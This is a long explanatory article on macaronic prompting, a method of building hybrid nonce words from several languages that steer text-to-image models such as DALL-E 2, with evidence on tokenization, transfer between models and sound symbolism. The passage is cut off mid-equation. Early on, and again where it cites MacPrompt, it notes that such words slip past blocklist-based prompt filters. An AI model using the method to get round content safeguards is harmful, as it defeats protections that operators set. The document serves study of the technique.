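# Macaronic prompting: invented hybrid words that steer text-to-image models

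## How an image generator reads a word it has never seen

In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), the philosopher Raphaël Millière showed that the image generator DALL-E 2 produced pictures of birds when given the prompt "uccoisegeljaros". He invented the word by joining pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds.

An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI presented in April 2022, draws birds when the prompt is "uccoisegeljaros", even though that word almost certainly appears in none of its training captions. "Uccoisegeljaros" is a nonce word, or invented word, made by joining parts of the words for "bird" in different languages. Millière calls the use of such hybrids macaronic prompting, after an old term for writing that mixes languages. A filter that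 checks prompts against a list of forbidden words will not catch them, because invented words are not on the list.

### From prompt to picture

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how DALL-E 2 processes a prompt. The software first splits the text into subword tokens, pieces of words that the model treats as single units. A neural network called the text encoder then turns the sequence of tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

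The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP also has an image encoder, and training adjusts the two together so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings, while mismatched pairs get different ones. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI did this with about 650 million images. After training, a caption about birds matches photographs of birds better than photographs of trains, and similarity of meaning can be calculated by comparing embeddings.

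Two more components make the picture. If y is the caption, x the picture and z the picture's CLIP embedding, then

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

The equation holds because every picture has exactly one CLIP embedding. A network called the "prior" models P(z | y). It takes the caption and its text embedding and generates an embedding that a matching picture might have. In the better of the two versions OpenAI tried, the prior generates two candidates and keeps the one that matches the text more closely. The decoder models P(x | z, y). It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture of 64 by 64 pixels remains. Two more networks enlarge the picture to 1,024 by 1,024. The version OpenAI put online had a modified architecture and a larger, filtered training set, so the published details fit it only approximately.

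No step in this process can flag a word as unknown. The Conversation noted in June 2022 that DALL-E 2 cannot report that a prompt makes no sense and will always generate some image. A good picture made from gibberish is therefore not evidence that the model associates the word with a meaning. Generation also involves chance, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The result that needs explaining is that one meaningless string can produce several separate pictures that all contain birds.

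### Why no word is unknown

The method for splitting words into tokens comes from machine translation. Around 2015, neural translation systems typically had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled words outside them poorly. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, solved this by adapting byte pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression algorithm from 1994. BPE starts with single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this as many times as the designer chooses. Common words end up as single symbols, while rare words remain split into several.

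Their toy example learns from four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot marks the end of a word. Each pair the method merges occurs twice in the list. After four merges, the method can handle "lower", which is not in the list.

| Merge | New symbol | "lower" after this merge |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | l o w e r · |
| r + · | r· | l o w e r· |
| l + o | lo | lo w e r· |
| lo + w | low | low e r· |
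| e + r· | er· | low er· |

The system therefore splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and a word-final "er", both of which appeared in its training text. In the worst case it splits a word into single letters, and only a character absent from that text could still cause a problem.

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch also expected a network to learn to translate new words from their parts, as a competent translator often can with German *Sonnensystem*, "solar system", from *Sonne* and *System*. Of 100 rare words they examined in their German data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and most of the hundred looked translatable piece by piece. But the merges depend only on frequency, so a token may be a meaningful part of a word or just a common fragment like "ter".

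The text encoder receives an invented word as a sequence of familiar tokens that appeared in the training captions. If some of those tokens occurred mostly in captions for pictures of birds, they can shift the embedding of the whole word towards birds. Millière explains macaronic prompting by associations of this kind between tokens and visual concepts.

BPE also gives the encoder each token as a single unit, without information about its spelling. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that this was one reason DALL-E 2 wrote so badly. When a prompt called for a sign or a caption, the model usually produced rows of letters that looked like writing but didn't spell anything. To draw a word correctly, it would have to have been trained on images that showed each of the word's tokens written out.

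### Languages that nobody planned for

Pieces of *uccelli* and *oiseaux* can only help if the model has learned something from Italian and French. Training on web data makes that likely. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) examined 128 million captioned images from a raw web crawl and estimated that only about a third of the captions were in English. Developers then filter such crawls, often using CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image. The remaining captions are mostly in English, but some are in other languages.

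How much non-English text reached CLIP is less clear than Millière's argument might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues list the original CLIP among models that rely exclusively on English data, and according to its model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, nobody purposefully trained or evaluated it in other languages. That wording doesn't rule out accidental exposure, and even a collection of English captions will contain loanwords and the names of foreign places and dishes. *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (Saxon and Wang, 2023) lists DALL-E 2 as trained with no language filter.

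Saxon and Wang's tests are better evidence than any description of the training data. They took 193 concrete nouns in seven languages, had nine models draw each noun ten times, and measured how closely the pictures resembled those for the English word. For DALL-E 2, the English pictures scored 61 against one another, on a scale where identical images score 100. Compared with the English pictures, those for Spanish words scored 55, German 54 and Hebrew 36. Even DALL-E mini, a small open-source imitation of OpenAI's first DALL-E, drew dogs for "big dog" in Spanish and Indonesian, though its training data was ostensibly all English. In Japanese it drew people. Across the models, a noun that worked in one language tended to work in others with the same script. Shared tokens would produce that pattern, but so would shared vocabulary and similar amounts of training text.

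Reviriego and Merino-Gómez (2022), in *Text to Image Generation*, got a similar result in a much smaller test of five everyday sentences in four languages. DALL-E 2 illustrated the Spanish sentences about as well as the English ones, but did clearly worse with Basque and Latin. It is therefore reasonable to assume that DALL-E 2 had learned many common nouns in the large European languages that Millière used.

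### The "hidden vocabulary"

Millière's paper was in part a response to a dispute that began about two months earlier. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022), computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, claimed that the gibberish in the model's pictures was not random. They had no access to the model's internals and worked only with prompts and pictures. They asked for an image likely to contain writing, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the letters that appeared as a new prompt. "Vicootes" produced vegetables. "Apoploe vesrreaitais", from the same picture, produced birds, and Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their crops. A string from a picture of two whales talking about food produced seafood when used as a prompt.

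Transcribing the letters took some judgement. Daras and Dimakis gave the whales' words as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", "or at least something close to that", and their project page has a shorter version. The page also spells the bird string two ways.

They reported that a second string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs and pests in only about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird string was much more consistent, but it produced flying insects in some styles, so "something that flies" described its effect better than "bird". A prompt that combined both strings produced birds eating bugs in some images and failed in others. Many strings did not work, and finding a good one took a lot of experimentation. They conjectured that the bird string works because CLIP's text encoder places it close to the word "bird", but they did not measure the distance.

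The finding spread on Twitter as the discovery of a secret language, and the research analyst Benjamin Hilton objected. When he added the style "3D render" to the bug string, the model drew undersea creatures and rocks instead of bugs, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. With "cartoons" it drew grandmothers, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. Hilton also repeated the whale experiment. Several attempts gave no legible text before one gave "Evve waeles", which he took for nonsense or a garbled "whales" (Felton, 2022, *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*). On this view, Daras had been lucky with the seafood. Yet Hilton granted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" returned birds every time, and that there was "for sure something to this".

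Daras replied that the vocabulary worked in easy prompts but failed in hard ones. HotHardware quotes him as saying that an adversarial attack, an input designed to make a system misbehave, would be a serious security problem even if it succeeded only one time in ten. That is a fair point about security, but it concedes most of the claim about language, because a word should not stop meaning "bug" when someone asks for a cartoon. The paper's title includes the word "vocabulary", and its text includes a passage on robustness and limitations and an acknowledgment of feedback from people on Twitter. It later appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

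The dispute had conflated the claim that certain meaningless strings consistently produce certain pictures with the claim that the model writes such strings into its images as meaningful messages. Joscha Bach separated the two early on, in a thread of 31 May 2022. He said the bird effect was not a hoax, but its connection to the writing in the pictures was spurious because that writing came out differently every time. Hilton's failed attempt to repeat the result with the whales also suggests that the connection is spurious. The bird string's effect remains a curiosity about how DALL-E 2 processes text, and Millière took up that effect.

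### Swifts and weavers

Millière pointed to the tokens that "apoploe" may share with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of the swift and weaver families of birds. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives "apo", "plo" and "e" as a likely division of the word. If that is right, the word consists largely of the tokens that begin the two family names, and CLIP may have been trained on captions of bird photographs that contain them. The Conversation had already noted the resemblance to Apodidae in June, and the DeepLearning.AI article credits a Twitter user with the earlier theory that "apo" and "plo" are common in Latin bird names.

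Some circumstantial evidence supports this explanation. The Conversation mentions that deleting single characters from the gibberish words changed the pictures in very specific ways, as one would expect if a missing letter changes where BPE splits a word. The poor results that Reviriego and Merino-Gómez had with Latin probably do not count against the theory, because their prompts were whole sentences about trains and televisions, with modern coinages such as "hamaxósticus ferrivia", whereas a bird's scientific name often appears beside its picture in an otherwise English text. Still, Millière said only that shared tokens may account for the effect "at least partially", and did not test this by swapping the tokens for others. The explanation also does not account for "vesrreaitais". Hilton, pressed for a guess, had instead suggested that the two words together look like the Latin name of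 a species.

Whatever the cause, Millière saw that the method offered no dependable way to get a string for a particular subject, such as lizards. Daras and Dimakis had to take the strings that DALL-E 2 happened to draw and test what, if anything, each one produced. Most produced nothing consistent.

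## Building hybrid words, and what the 2022 tests showed

With macaronic prompting, Millière could start from the subject he wanted DALL-E 2 to draw. If the method works, anyone with a few dictionaries can make a prompt string for lizards without waiting for one to appear in a generated image.

### Languages mixed within a word

"Macaronic" comes from an Italian word for a kind of dumpling that people regarded as coarse peasant food. Macaronic Latin was an often comic jumble in which everyday words had Latin endings. Bilingual speakers in many countries also mix two languages in ordinary speech, within one sentence or even one word, which linguists call code-mixing. Millière cites a study of it from Pakistan, Dilshad (2007). *Verb Hybridization* lists "studenton", "buson" and "floweron" among the words people use in everyday Urdu there. Each is an English noun with an Urdu plural ending.

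Such words are much rarer than whole English words used in Urdu. A year earlier, Dilshad counted 120 English nouns but only six hybrid nouns in a fifty-minute television discussion of higher education, reported in *Language Hybridization and Code Mixing in Pakistani Talk Shows*. Three of the six were "feesain", for fees. All six had Urdu plural endings, and Dilshad adds that such hybrids carry little prestige.

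Millière's hybrids are built differently from these. "Buson" is the whole word "bus" with a grammatical ending, whereas "uccoisegeljaros" joins fragments of four words for the same thing, and none of the fragments has a grammatical role. The nearest parallel in Dilshad's material is a type of South Asian compound such as "disko nrutya" ("disco dance"), where a word from one language partly repeats the meaning of the English word.

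### Cutting up the birds

A hybrid's spelling shows fairly clearly where its pieces come from. In the table, brackets enclose the letters the hybrid leaves out.

| Hybrid | Subject | Italian | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uccoisegeljaros | birds | ucc(elli) | oise(aux) | (Vö)gel | (pá)jaros |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | (uc)cell(i) | ois(e)aux | V(ögel) | pájar(os) |
| oisvogajaro | birds | | ois(eaux) | Vög(el) | (p)ájaro(s) |
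| farpapmaripterling | butterfly | far(falla) | pap(illon) | (Schmet)terling | marip(osa) |
| maripofarterling | butterfly | far(falla) | | (Schmet)terling | maripo(sa) |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizard | lucert(ola) | (lé)zard | Eide(chse) | lagar(to) |
| falaiscoglieklippantilado | cliff | (s)coglie(ra) | falais(e) | Klipp(e) | (ac)antilado |

There is no fixed rule for building a hybrid word. A piece can come from the beginning, middle or end of a word. "Voiscellpajaraux" uses the French word twice, and "oisvogajaro" omits the Italian one. Neighbouring pieces can also share a letter, as the pieces of *falaise* and *scogliera* share an "s".

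Millière reports that "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" also produced birds, although their pieces do not follow the token boundaries of the source words. The model never receives the pieces separately. Its software splits the finished hybrid into tokens afresh, and byte pair encoding can merge letters across a join. The method also marks the ends of words, so the "gel" that ends *Vögel* is probably a different token from the "gel" inside "uccoisegeljaros". Cutting at token boundaries therefore does not guarantee that the original tokens appear in the hybrid, and the spelling alone cannot show which tokens influenced the image.

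### Butterflies, education and exasperation

Millière's table of further examples includes animals, objects and abstractions such as "education" and "exasperation". Discover's *Made-Up Words Trick AI Text-To-Image Generators* (2022) cites the word for cliffs, "insekafetti" for bugs and "coniglapkaninc" for rabbits.

The concrete nouns are a better test because people rarely disagree about whether a picture contains a butterfly, while many pictures could pass for exasperation. The source words for the exasperation hybrid also differ in meaning. The German one means disappointment, and a glum face would fit either meaning.

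Hybrids also worked inside English sentences. "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" produced a lizard eating a butterfly. This goes beyond the mixed results that Daras and Dimakis got from combining their bird and bug strings. However, the English words "an", "eating" and "a" already established that one thing eats another, so the hybrids only had to supply the two animals. Because lizards eat butterflies in real life, a butterfly eating a lizard would have been a harder test of whether each hybrid kept its role as eater or eaten.

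The pieces can also come from a single language. Millière blended English words too, for example combining "happy" and "cheerful" into "happeerful". An English reader can guess what that means. A word built from four languages is much harder for a person to recognise, which matters if the purpose is to hide its meaning.

Millière concluded that hybrid words can be made for "virtually any subject as needed". His varied examples make this plausible for common things with well-known names, but he doesn't report how many hybrids he tried or how many failed, so his success rate is unknown.

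### Mushrooms and houses

Millière also tested transfer, meaning whether the same prompt has the same effect on a different model, and some hybrids failed in the much smaller DALL-E mini. "Maripofarterling" produced butterflies in both models, but "Farpapmaripterling", which had produced butterflies in DALL-E 2, produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini. The bird and lizard hybrids produced houses there.

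The two butterfly words both contain "far" and end in "terling". The one that transferred has no French piece, starts with the Spanish piece and keeps one more letter of *mariposa*. Any of these differences could be the reason it transferred, and it isn't possible to tell which from the pictures.

Two unrelated hybrids both produced houses, which seems to reflect a more general failure. Saxon and Wang found that models sometimes draw a stock scene when a word gives them too little information. For example, DALL-E 2 consistently drew desert or Mediterranean scenery when prompted with the Hebrew word for "eye", and several models drew similar landscapes for other Hebrew words.

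The transfer of even one hybrid is interesting because the two systems have little in common. Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, the developers' account, describes the smaller one. The table compares it with DALL-E 2, using Ramesh and colleagues' figures for the latter. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training.

| | DALL-E mini | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.4 billion | 3.5 billion in the decoder alone |
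| Captioned images for training the generator | about 15 million | about 250 million |
| Encoder for the prompt | BART, a language model | CLIP's text encoder |
| Method of making the picture | predicts 256 image tokens in sequence | removes noise from a random start |
| Language of the captions | English | no language filter |

BART also has its own tokenizer, which may split the same hybrid into different pieces. Still, the two systems may not be fully independent. DALL-E mini's developers generated 128 candidates for each of their sample prompts and kept the eight that CLIP scored as the best matches. If the version Millière used included this step, CLIP's associations could have helped select the butterflies.

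### Are larger models more susceptible?

Millière conjectured that larger models are more susceptible to macaronic prompting. This is plausible because a larger model trained on more captions has more opportunity to learn which images go with foreign words and their fragments. But comparing two models can't establish the conjecture when they differ in every row of the table. The amount of training data, the language of the captions or the tokenizer could explain the result just as well as size.

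DALL-E mini was also unreliable in general. Its developers reported that it usually drew unrealistic animals, and that it drew a good logo of an avocado-shaped armchair but produced nothing relevant for "a logo of a computer". A model this unreliable will fail on some hybrids for reasons unrelated to their being hybrids. Poor handling of Spanish is probably not the main reason, because Reviriego and Merino-Gómez tested the same project under its later name, Craiyon, and judged its pictures for Spanish sentences about as good as those for English. They did not test German, French or Italian.

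Saxon and Wang's data allow a somewhat fairer comparison of model sizes because they include DALL-E Mega, a larger version of DALL-E mini. In the table of their similarity scores, the English column shows how similar the English pictures are to one another, and the last two columns give each foreign score divided by the English one.

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Spanish ÷ English | German ÷ English |
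|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E mini | 78 | 59 | 50 | 76% | 64% |
| DALL-E Mega | 81 | 65 | 64 | 80% | 79% |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 90% | 89% |

Mega scores higher than mini in both languages, as the conjecture would predict. DALL-E 2's raw scores are lower than Mega's, but its English pictures vary more among themselves, which limits its other scores. When each model's English score is treated as its maximum, DALL-E 2 ranks first.

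This is mild support for the idea that larger models know more foreign nouns, but even mini and Mega differ in more than size. According to Hugging Face's *DALL·E Mini Model Card*, mini trained for three days on a single unit of Google's AI chips, while Mega had already trained for about six weeks on a far larger cluster by June 2022. The public app called "dalle-mini" incorporated both models, according to the card, so we can't tell from the name alone which one drew the mushrooms. All of these scores are also for real words, so they don't show how a model will handle a word made of fragments.

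### Four birds out of four

The evidence from DALL-E 2 consists of sample pictures. Millière describes those for the further examples as not cherry-picked, meaning he did not choose the most convincing pictures for each word. But this leaves open how he chose the words. If an experimenter tries several hybrids for a subject and publishes only the one that works, the method will look too reliable even if the pictures for that word are a fair sample.

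The samples are also small. DALL-E 2 returned four pictures per prompt by default, as Reviriego and Merino-Gómez mention. If a hybrid produced a bird only half the time and the pictures were independent, one run in sixteen would still show four birds, since (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. To rule out a success rate of 90% or lower at the usual 95% confidence level, an experimenter would need 29 birds in a row.

Millière's tests are enough to show that the effect exists, though not how often a new hybrid will work. A meaningless string might by chance produce the same subject again and again, as "Apoploe vesrreaitais" did with birds. But it is very unlikely to produce a subject that somebody chose in advance. Millière's hybrids did this for birds, butterflies, lizards, cliffs and more, which luck can't reasonably explain.

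They also lack control strings, which would help to show why the hybrids work. One control could scramble a hybrid's letters, and others could each leave out one of its pieces. The lizard word, for example, ends in "zard", which is the ending of the English "lizard" as well as the French *lézard*. Without controls, we can't tell whether its Italian, German and Spanish pieces added anything.

One author made all the hybrids, using only five European languages. These languages share an alphabet and many word roots, so their words are easy to join and often contain similar fragments. DALL-E 2 also handled these languages relatively well. Saxon and Wang gave it scores of only 44 for Chinese nouns and 42 for Japanese, well below its scores for Spanish and German. Hybrids that draw on less familiar languages may well do worse.

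### After DALL-E 2

Repeating the tests with more pictures and proper controls would answer many of these questions, but the original model is no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed DALL-E 2 from its API, the service through which developers use its models, on 12 May 2026. ChatGPT users lost their last access to any DALL-E model on 30 August, according to Notebookcheck (2026). Researchers can still run DALL-E mini and the versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download.

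Later research has mostly studied related topics. *NeoBabel* (2025), which presents a multilingual image generator, includes a test in which prompts switch between English and another language within a sentence, rather than within a word as hybrids do. It calls the effect of such switching on image generation "largely unexplored". *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses nonsense words in Stable Diffusion, but to study the associations of sound clusters such as the "gl" in "glow" and "glitter". The closest successor is *MacPrompt* (2026), by Ye, Liu and colleagues, which applies macaronic prompting to the safety measures of text-to-image models.

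The most relevant evidence for the commercial generators of 2026 is an informal trial. In September, Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Refuses to Dream*, gave random numbers and strings to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Stable Diffusion produced unrelated scenes, including a container ship and a golden robotic bee in a snowy forest, and none of its pictures contained text.

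The other two mostly tried to display the input or make sense of it. Gemini engraved the number 763530653 on a brass plate on a wooden door. OpenAI's model turned one long identifier into a diagram explaining its parts. When Gonzalez asked Gemini to take a number as inspiration, it returned no picture, only an explanation that the number was a computer timestamp for a day in July 1999. There were exceptions. Given one string of 256 characters, Gemini produced a picture of a mountain lake with a red canoe.

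Gonzalez also gave Gemini seven different random numbers, and it put all seven on old metal objects such as plates and keys. Someone who had repeatedly tested only one of those numbers might have concluded that it meant "brass plate". The consistency came from how the model handles short numbers in general. Control strings help catch this kind of mistake.

The trial included no hybrid words, but its results suggest two ways a model might handle them. In one case Gemini split 186561909 into the years 1865 and 1909 and drew a genealogist's office. A model that splits a string into meaningful parts might well find *uccelli* and *oiseaux* in "uccoisegeljaros" and draw birds. It might equally treat the word as a name and paint it on a shop sign. Google and OpenAI don't publish how these models process a prompt, so only a test would show which happens. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-image-2 on 10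 February 2027, so that model would have to be tested before then.

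## Whether the model responds to word pieces or to the look of the whole word

Millière also described a looser method, evocative prompting. The invented word only has to resemble a class of words, such as Latin species names, and needn't contain a piece of any real word. If both methods work, it isn't obvious why a given hybrid produces a particular picture, especially an unintended one.

### Invented species and invented villages

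The clearest cases are prompts that imitate the two-part Latin names of species, which made more than one model draw organisms. DALL-E 2 also responded to invented drug names such as "vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen". Invented place names produced matching scenery: a German or Austrian village for "Woldenbüchel", an old Italian town for "Valtorigiano" and, in DALL-E 2, a historic French town for "Beaussoncour".

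A Latin-looking name can also contain English. DALL-E 2 drew cute mammals for "cutiosus adorablensis", aquatic animals for "watosus swimensis", and scorpions and other creepy-crawlies for "scariosus ferocianensis". The Latin endings seem to determine that the subject is an organism, and the English pieces seem to determine what kind. But Millière didn't test the parts separately, and "cute adorable" might produce a kitten without the Latin endings.

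He considered evocative prompting the less controllable method. It offers no systematic way to make a word for a chosen subject, and mostly produces vague associations with a whole domain.

"The look of a word" is a loose expression here, because the text encoder receives tokens, not letters. An ending like "-ensis" can influence the picture only through its tokens, which are also word pieces. Unlike the pieces of *oiseaux*, they occur in a great many species names and don't point to any one animal. Some of the invented place names also have real parts, such as *val*, which is Italian for "valley", and *Büchel*, which is a village in Germany. The two methods therefore differ in degree, with macaronic prompting using pieces typical of one word and evocative prompting using pieces typical of a whole class.

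### French words and French houses

Millière did not settle why DALL-E mini drew houses for "voiscellpajaraux" and "eidelucertlagarzard", which are hybrids of words for bird and lizard. He suggested that these might be successes of evocative prompting instead of failures of macaronic prompting. On this view, the strings looked French, so the model drew French-looking architecture.

French-looking spelling is a reasonable explanation for the houses in the case of "voiscellpajaraux", which ends in "aux" like many French plurals. It is a weaker explanation for the lizard word, which begins with German and has only "zard" from French. DALL-E mini's response to "Beaussoncour" also counts against it, because that word looks more French than either hybrid, but the model drew something like 17th-century French portraits, not buildings. A stock scene, like those Saxon and Wang describe, would explain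 the houses at least as well. Testing nonsense strings that look Finnish or Turkish would have helped to decide between the two explanations. If those strings had produced houses too, the French spelling would have been irrelevant.

The results are also hard to score, because if pictures of birds count as a macaronic success and pictures of houses as an evocative one, very few pictures can count as a failure. Testing the evocative explanation requires predicting what the picture will show before anyone sees it.

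The evidence suggests that DALL-E 2 responds to word pieces. Three hybrids that produced birds, "uccoisegeljaros", "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", share source words but don't look much alike. The first has a Spanish ending and the second a French one. Millière thought that differences in training data, size and architecture might lead one model to respond to the pieces of a word and another to its general appearance.

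### Two hundred nonsense words

Andrew Fraser ran a much larger test of invented words in February 2026, reported in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which reads prompts with a CLIP text encoder. The inspiration was "Crungus", a nonsense word that became famous in 2022 because image generators kept drawing the same kind of creature for it. Fraser attributes this to its sounds: "cr" as in "crumble", "ung" as in "dungeon" and "us" as in Latin species names.

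Fraser also states that the word was in no training data, which is doubtful. According to Analytics Insight's *AI is Creating Digital Cryptids Back to Back!*, several games have a character named Crungus, and the slang website Urban Dictionary had entries from 2018 onwards that described a monster. The model may have reproduced something from its training data.

Fraser made 200 new words of this type by combining ten beginnings such as "cr" and "sn", ten middles such as "ash" and "oom", and eight endings such as "oid" and "ix". Some linguists hold that such sound clusters have a loose shared meaning, such as light for "gl". Fraser compared the new words with 100 random pronounceable words like "diwoz", 50 consonant strings like "nkblq", and four known words ("crungus", "goblin", "fungus" and "mushroom"). Stable Diffusion generated 16 images for each, 5,664 in all.

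Fraser then used CLIP's image encoder to find each picture's nearest neighbour, the most similar picture in the whole collection. A word's score, called Purity@1, is the share of its pictures whose nearest neighbour comes from the same word:

Purity@1 = (pictures whose nearest neighbour has the same prompt) ÷ 16

A score of 1 means every picture most resembles another picture generated from the same word. If prompts had no influence on the pictures, the expected score would be 15 ÷ 5,663, or about 0.003.

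| Group | Words | Mean Purity@1 | Median | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 (3.5%) |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 (2%) |
| Consonant strings | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| Known words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 (25%) |

The sound-cluster words scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the random ones, a medium-sized effect that is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.00001). The pronounceable words scored somewhat higher than the consonant strings, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.158). Fraser's conclusion that pronounceability alone does not produce coherent pictures is too strong, because a test with 100 words in one group and 50 in the other would fail to detect a true difference of the observed size about seven times in ten.

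Purity@1 also measures only consistency, so it doesn't show whether a "cr" word produces images related to crashing or crumbling. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model hasn't learned a word, either. The mean and median scores for the four known words imply that one of them scored only 5 out of 16. If that word was "fungus", it may have scored low because its images resembled those for "mushroom".

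### "Crashor" and "crashax"

The 200 sound-cluster words differ from the random pronounceable ones in at least two ways besides the sound clusters, which Fraser describes as the only systematic difference. The sound-cluster words have five to nine letters, while the random ones have three to five. Also, about 25 of the 100 combinations of the ten beginnings and ten middles are ordinary English words, including "crash", "broom", "sloth" and "skunk". Fraser removed a candidate only if the complete string was in a dictionary, so "skunkoid" would have passed.

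This matters most for the seven words with perfect scores. Fraser checked each for signs that the model was retrieving something it had already learned. He disqualified four and presented the other three as new visual concepts made from sound alone.

| Word | Real word inside it | Did Fraser disqualify it? |
|---|---|---|
| crashor | crash | yes |
| crashax | crash, ax | no |
| groomus | groom | yes |
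| broomix | broom | no |
| drudgea | drudge | yes |
| skogum | *skog*, Swedish for "forest" | yes |
| snudgeoid | none obvious | no |

The rule is sensible, but Fraser did not apply it consistently. He excluded "crashor" because "crash" is a complete English word, but kept "crashax", which contains the same word and produced dune buggies. He also excluded "groomus", which produced pictures of weddings and grooming, although he kept "broomix", which has the same structure. Fraser even explains "broomix" as "broom" plus the ending of Asterix and Obelix, which fits the Franco-Belgian comic characters in its pictures.

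A consistent rule would leave only "snudgeoid", which produced robots. The word shares its ending with "android" and "humanoid", so a piece may be responsible here too. But the ending can't be the whole explanation, because the test included 25 other words ending in "oid", and a perfect score means that none of their pictures was the nearest neighbour of a "snudgeoid" picture.

Five of the seven words with perfect scores contain a whole English word, compared with about a quarter of the possible combinations. The two random words with perfect scores are also real: "gopis" are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and "Coxen" is in the name of an Australian parrot. The most consistent pictures came mainly from words with recognisable pieces, which favours Millière's explanation over sound symbolism.

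"Skogum" is in effect an accidental macaronic word. Fraser assembled it from "sk", "og" and "um" with no forest in mind, but it combines "skog", the Swedish word for "forest", with a Latin ending, and Stable Diffusion drew forests. This finding is based on 16 pictures, but the Swedish explanation came after them, and many short strings will match a word in some language if you search enough languages.

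None of this removes the difference between the group averages. Whole English words probably explain some of it, but "sl" forms more of them than any other beginning and has the second-lowest mean, 0.324. Sound symbolism doesn't explain the difference any better. The textbook cluster "gl" has the lowest mean of the ten beginnings, 0.273, and "ix", which Fraser calls arguably the strongest cluster in the data, has the lowest of the eight endings, 0.295. The endings with the highest means were "ling" (0.452), "us" and "oid" (both 0.445), which are common in names for creatures. That looks like evocative prompting in Millière's sense, where an ending suggests a class of things.

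### Kiki, bouba and "Pridge"

*Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) had already tested sound symbolism more directly, in Stable Diffusion and CLIP. It looked for an effect known from a classic psychology experiment, in which people see a spiky shape and a round one and decide which is "kiki" and which is "bouba". Most people call the spiky one "kiki".

Alper and Averbuch-Elor generated 648 three-syllable words. Half combined the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x with the vowels e and i, as in "kitaki". The other half combined b, d, g, m, n and l with o and u, as in "bodubo". The vowel a could appear in either half. For each word, Stable Diffusion generated 50 images of an object in that word's "shape". They then placed each word's average image embedding on a scale from round to sharp, built from the embeddings of 20 adjectives such as "plump" and "spiky".

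In Stable Diffusion, a randomly chosen "sharp" word scores higher than a randomly chosen "round" one 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure is 77% for CLIP's text embeddings and between 59% and 63% for three other image generators. People matched "kiki" and "bouba" to the right pictures 73% of the time, but only 55% of the time for the other invented words.

Later work casts some doubt on the result. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) found no such effect in two other models that combine images and text, BLIP2 and ViLT. For CLIP, whether the effect appeared depended on how it was tested and analysed.

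Few of these invented words obviously contain pieces of words for sharp or round things, so the 2023 result somewhat supports the idea that spelling in general has an influence. But the influence is slight, and it affects how angular an object looks rather than which object appears, so it would not explain why an invented word produces a bird. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also leave open what role the tokens play, and report that invented words close to a real English word sometimes produced the object that word names.

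An invented word can closely resemble a real one without CLIP treating the two alike. *IPA-CLIP* (Matsuhira, Hirayama and colleagues, 2023) plotted the embeddings of "bridge" and several similar-sounding invented words. CLIP placed none of the invented words near "bridge", not even "Pridge". The paper's own encoder, trained to read pronunciations, placed "Pridge" and "Britch" very close to "bridge".

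They also changed the first consonant in each of 216 object names, such as "desk" to "zesk", and tested whether both encoders could match each altered word to its original among the 216. The pronunciation encoder did better than CLIP throughout, with accuracy 13.7 percentage points higher where the old and new consonants were most alike.

"Pridge" and "bridge" look almost the same to a human reader, but changing the first letter can change how the tokenizer splits the rest of the word. This counts against the simple account that the model responds to how similar two words look. The plot is only suggestive, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances. CLIP is also somewhat sensitive to resemblance. For four test words, its similarity rankings correlated with people's judgements of how alike words sound, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.59.

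"Pridge" is not a fair test of evocative prompting either, because an invented species name has to resemble a class of names and can keep the whole ending typical of that class.

### Halfway between a calf and a cave

For the word-piece explanation to hold, the text encoder must give a hybrid an embedding near those of its source words, and the generator must turn that embedding into a sensible picture. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about the generator's step.

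They took 1,000 random pairs of English nouns and mixed the text embeddings of each pair:

e = r · e(A) + (1 − r) · e(B)

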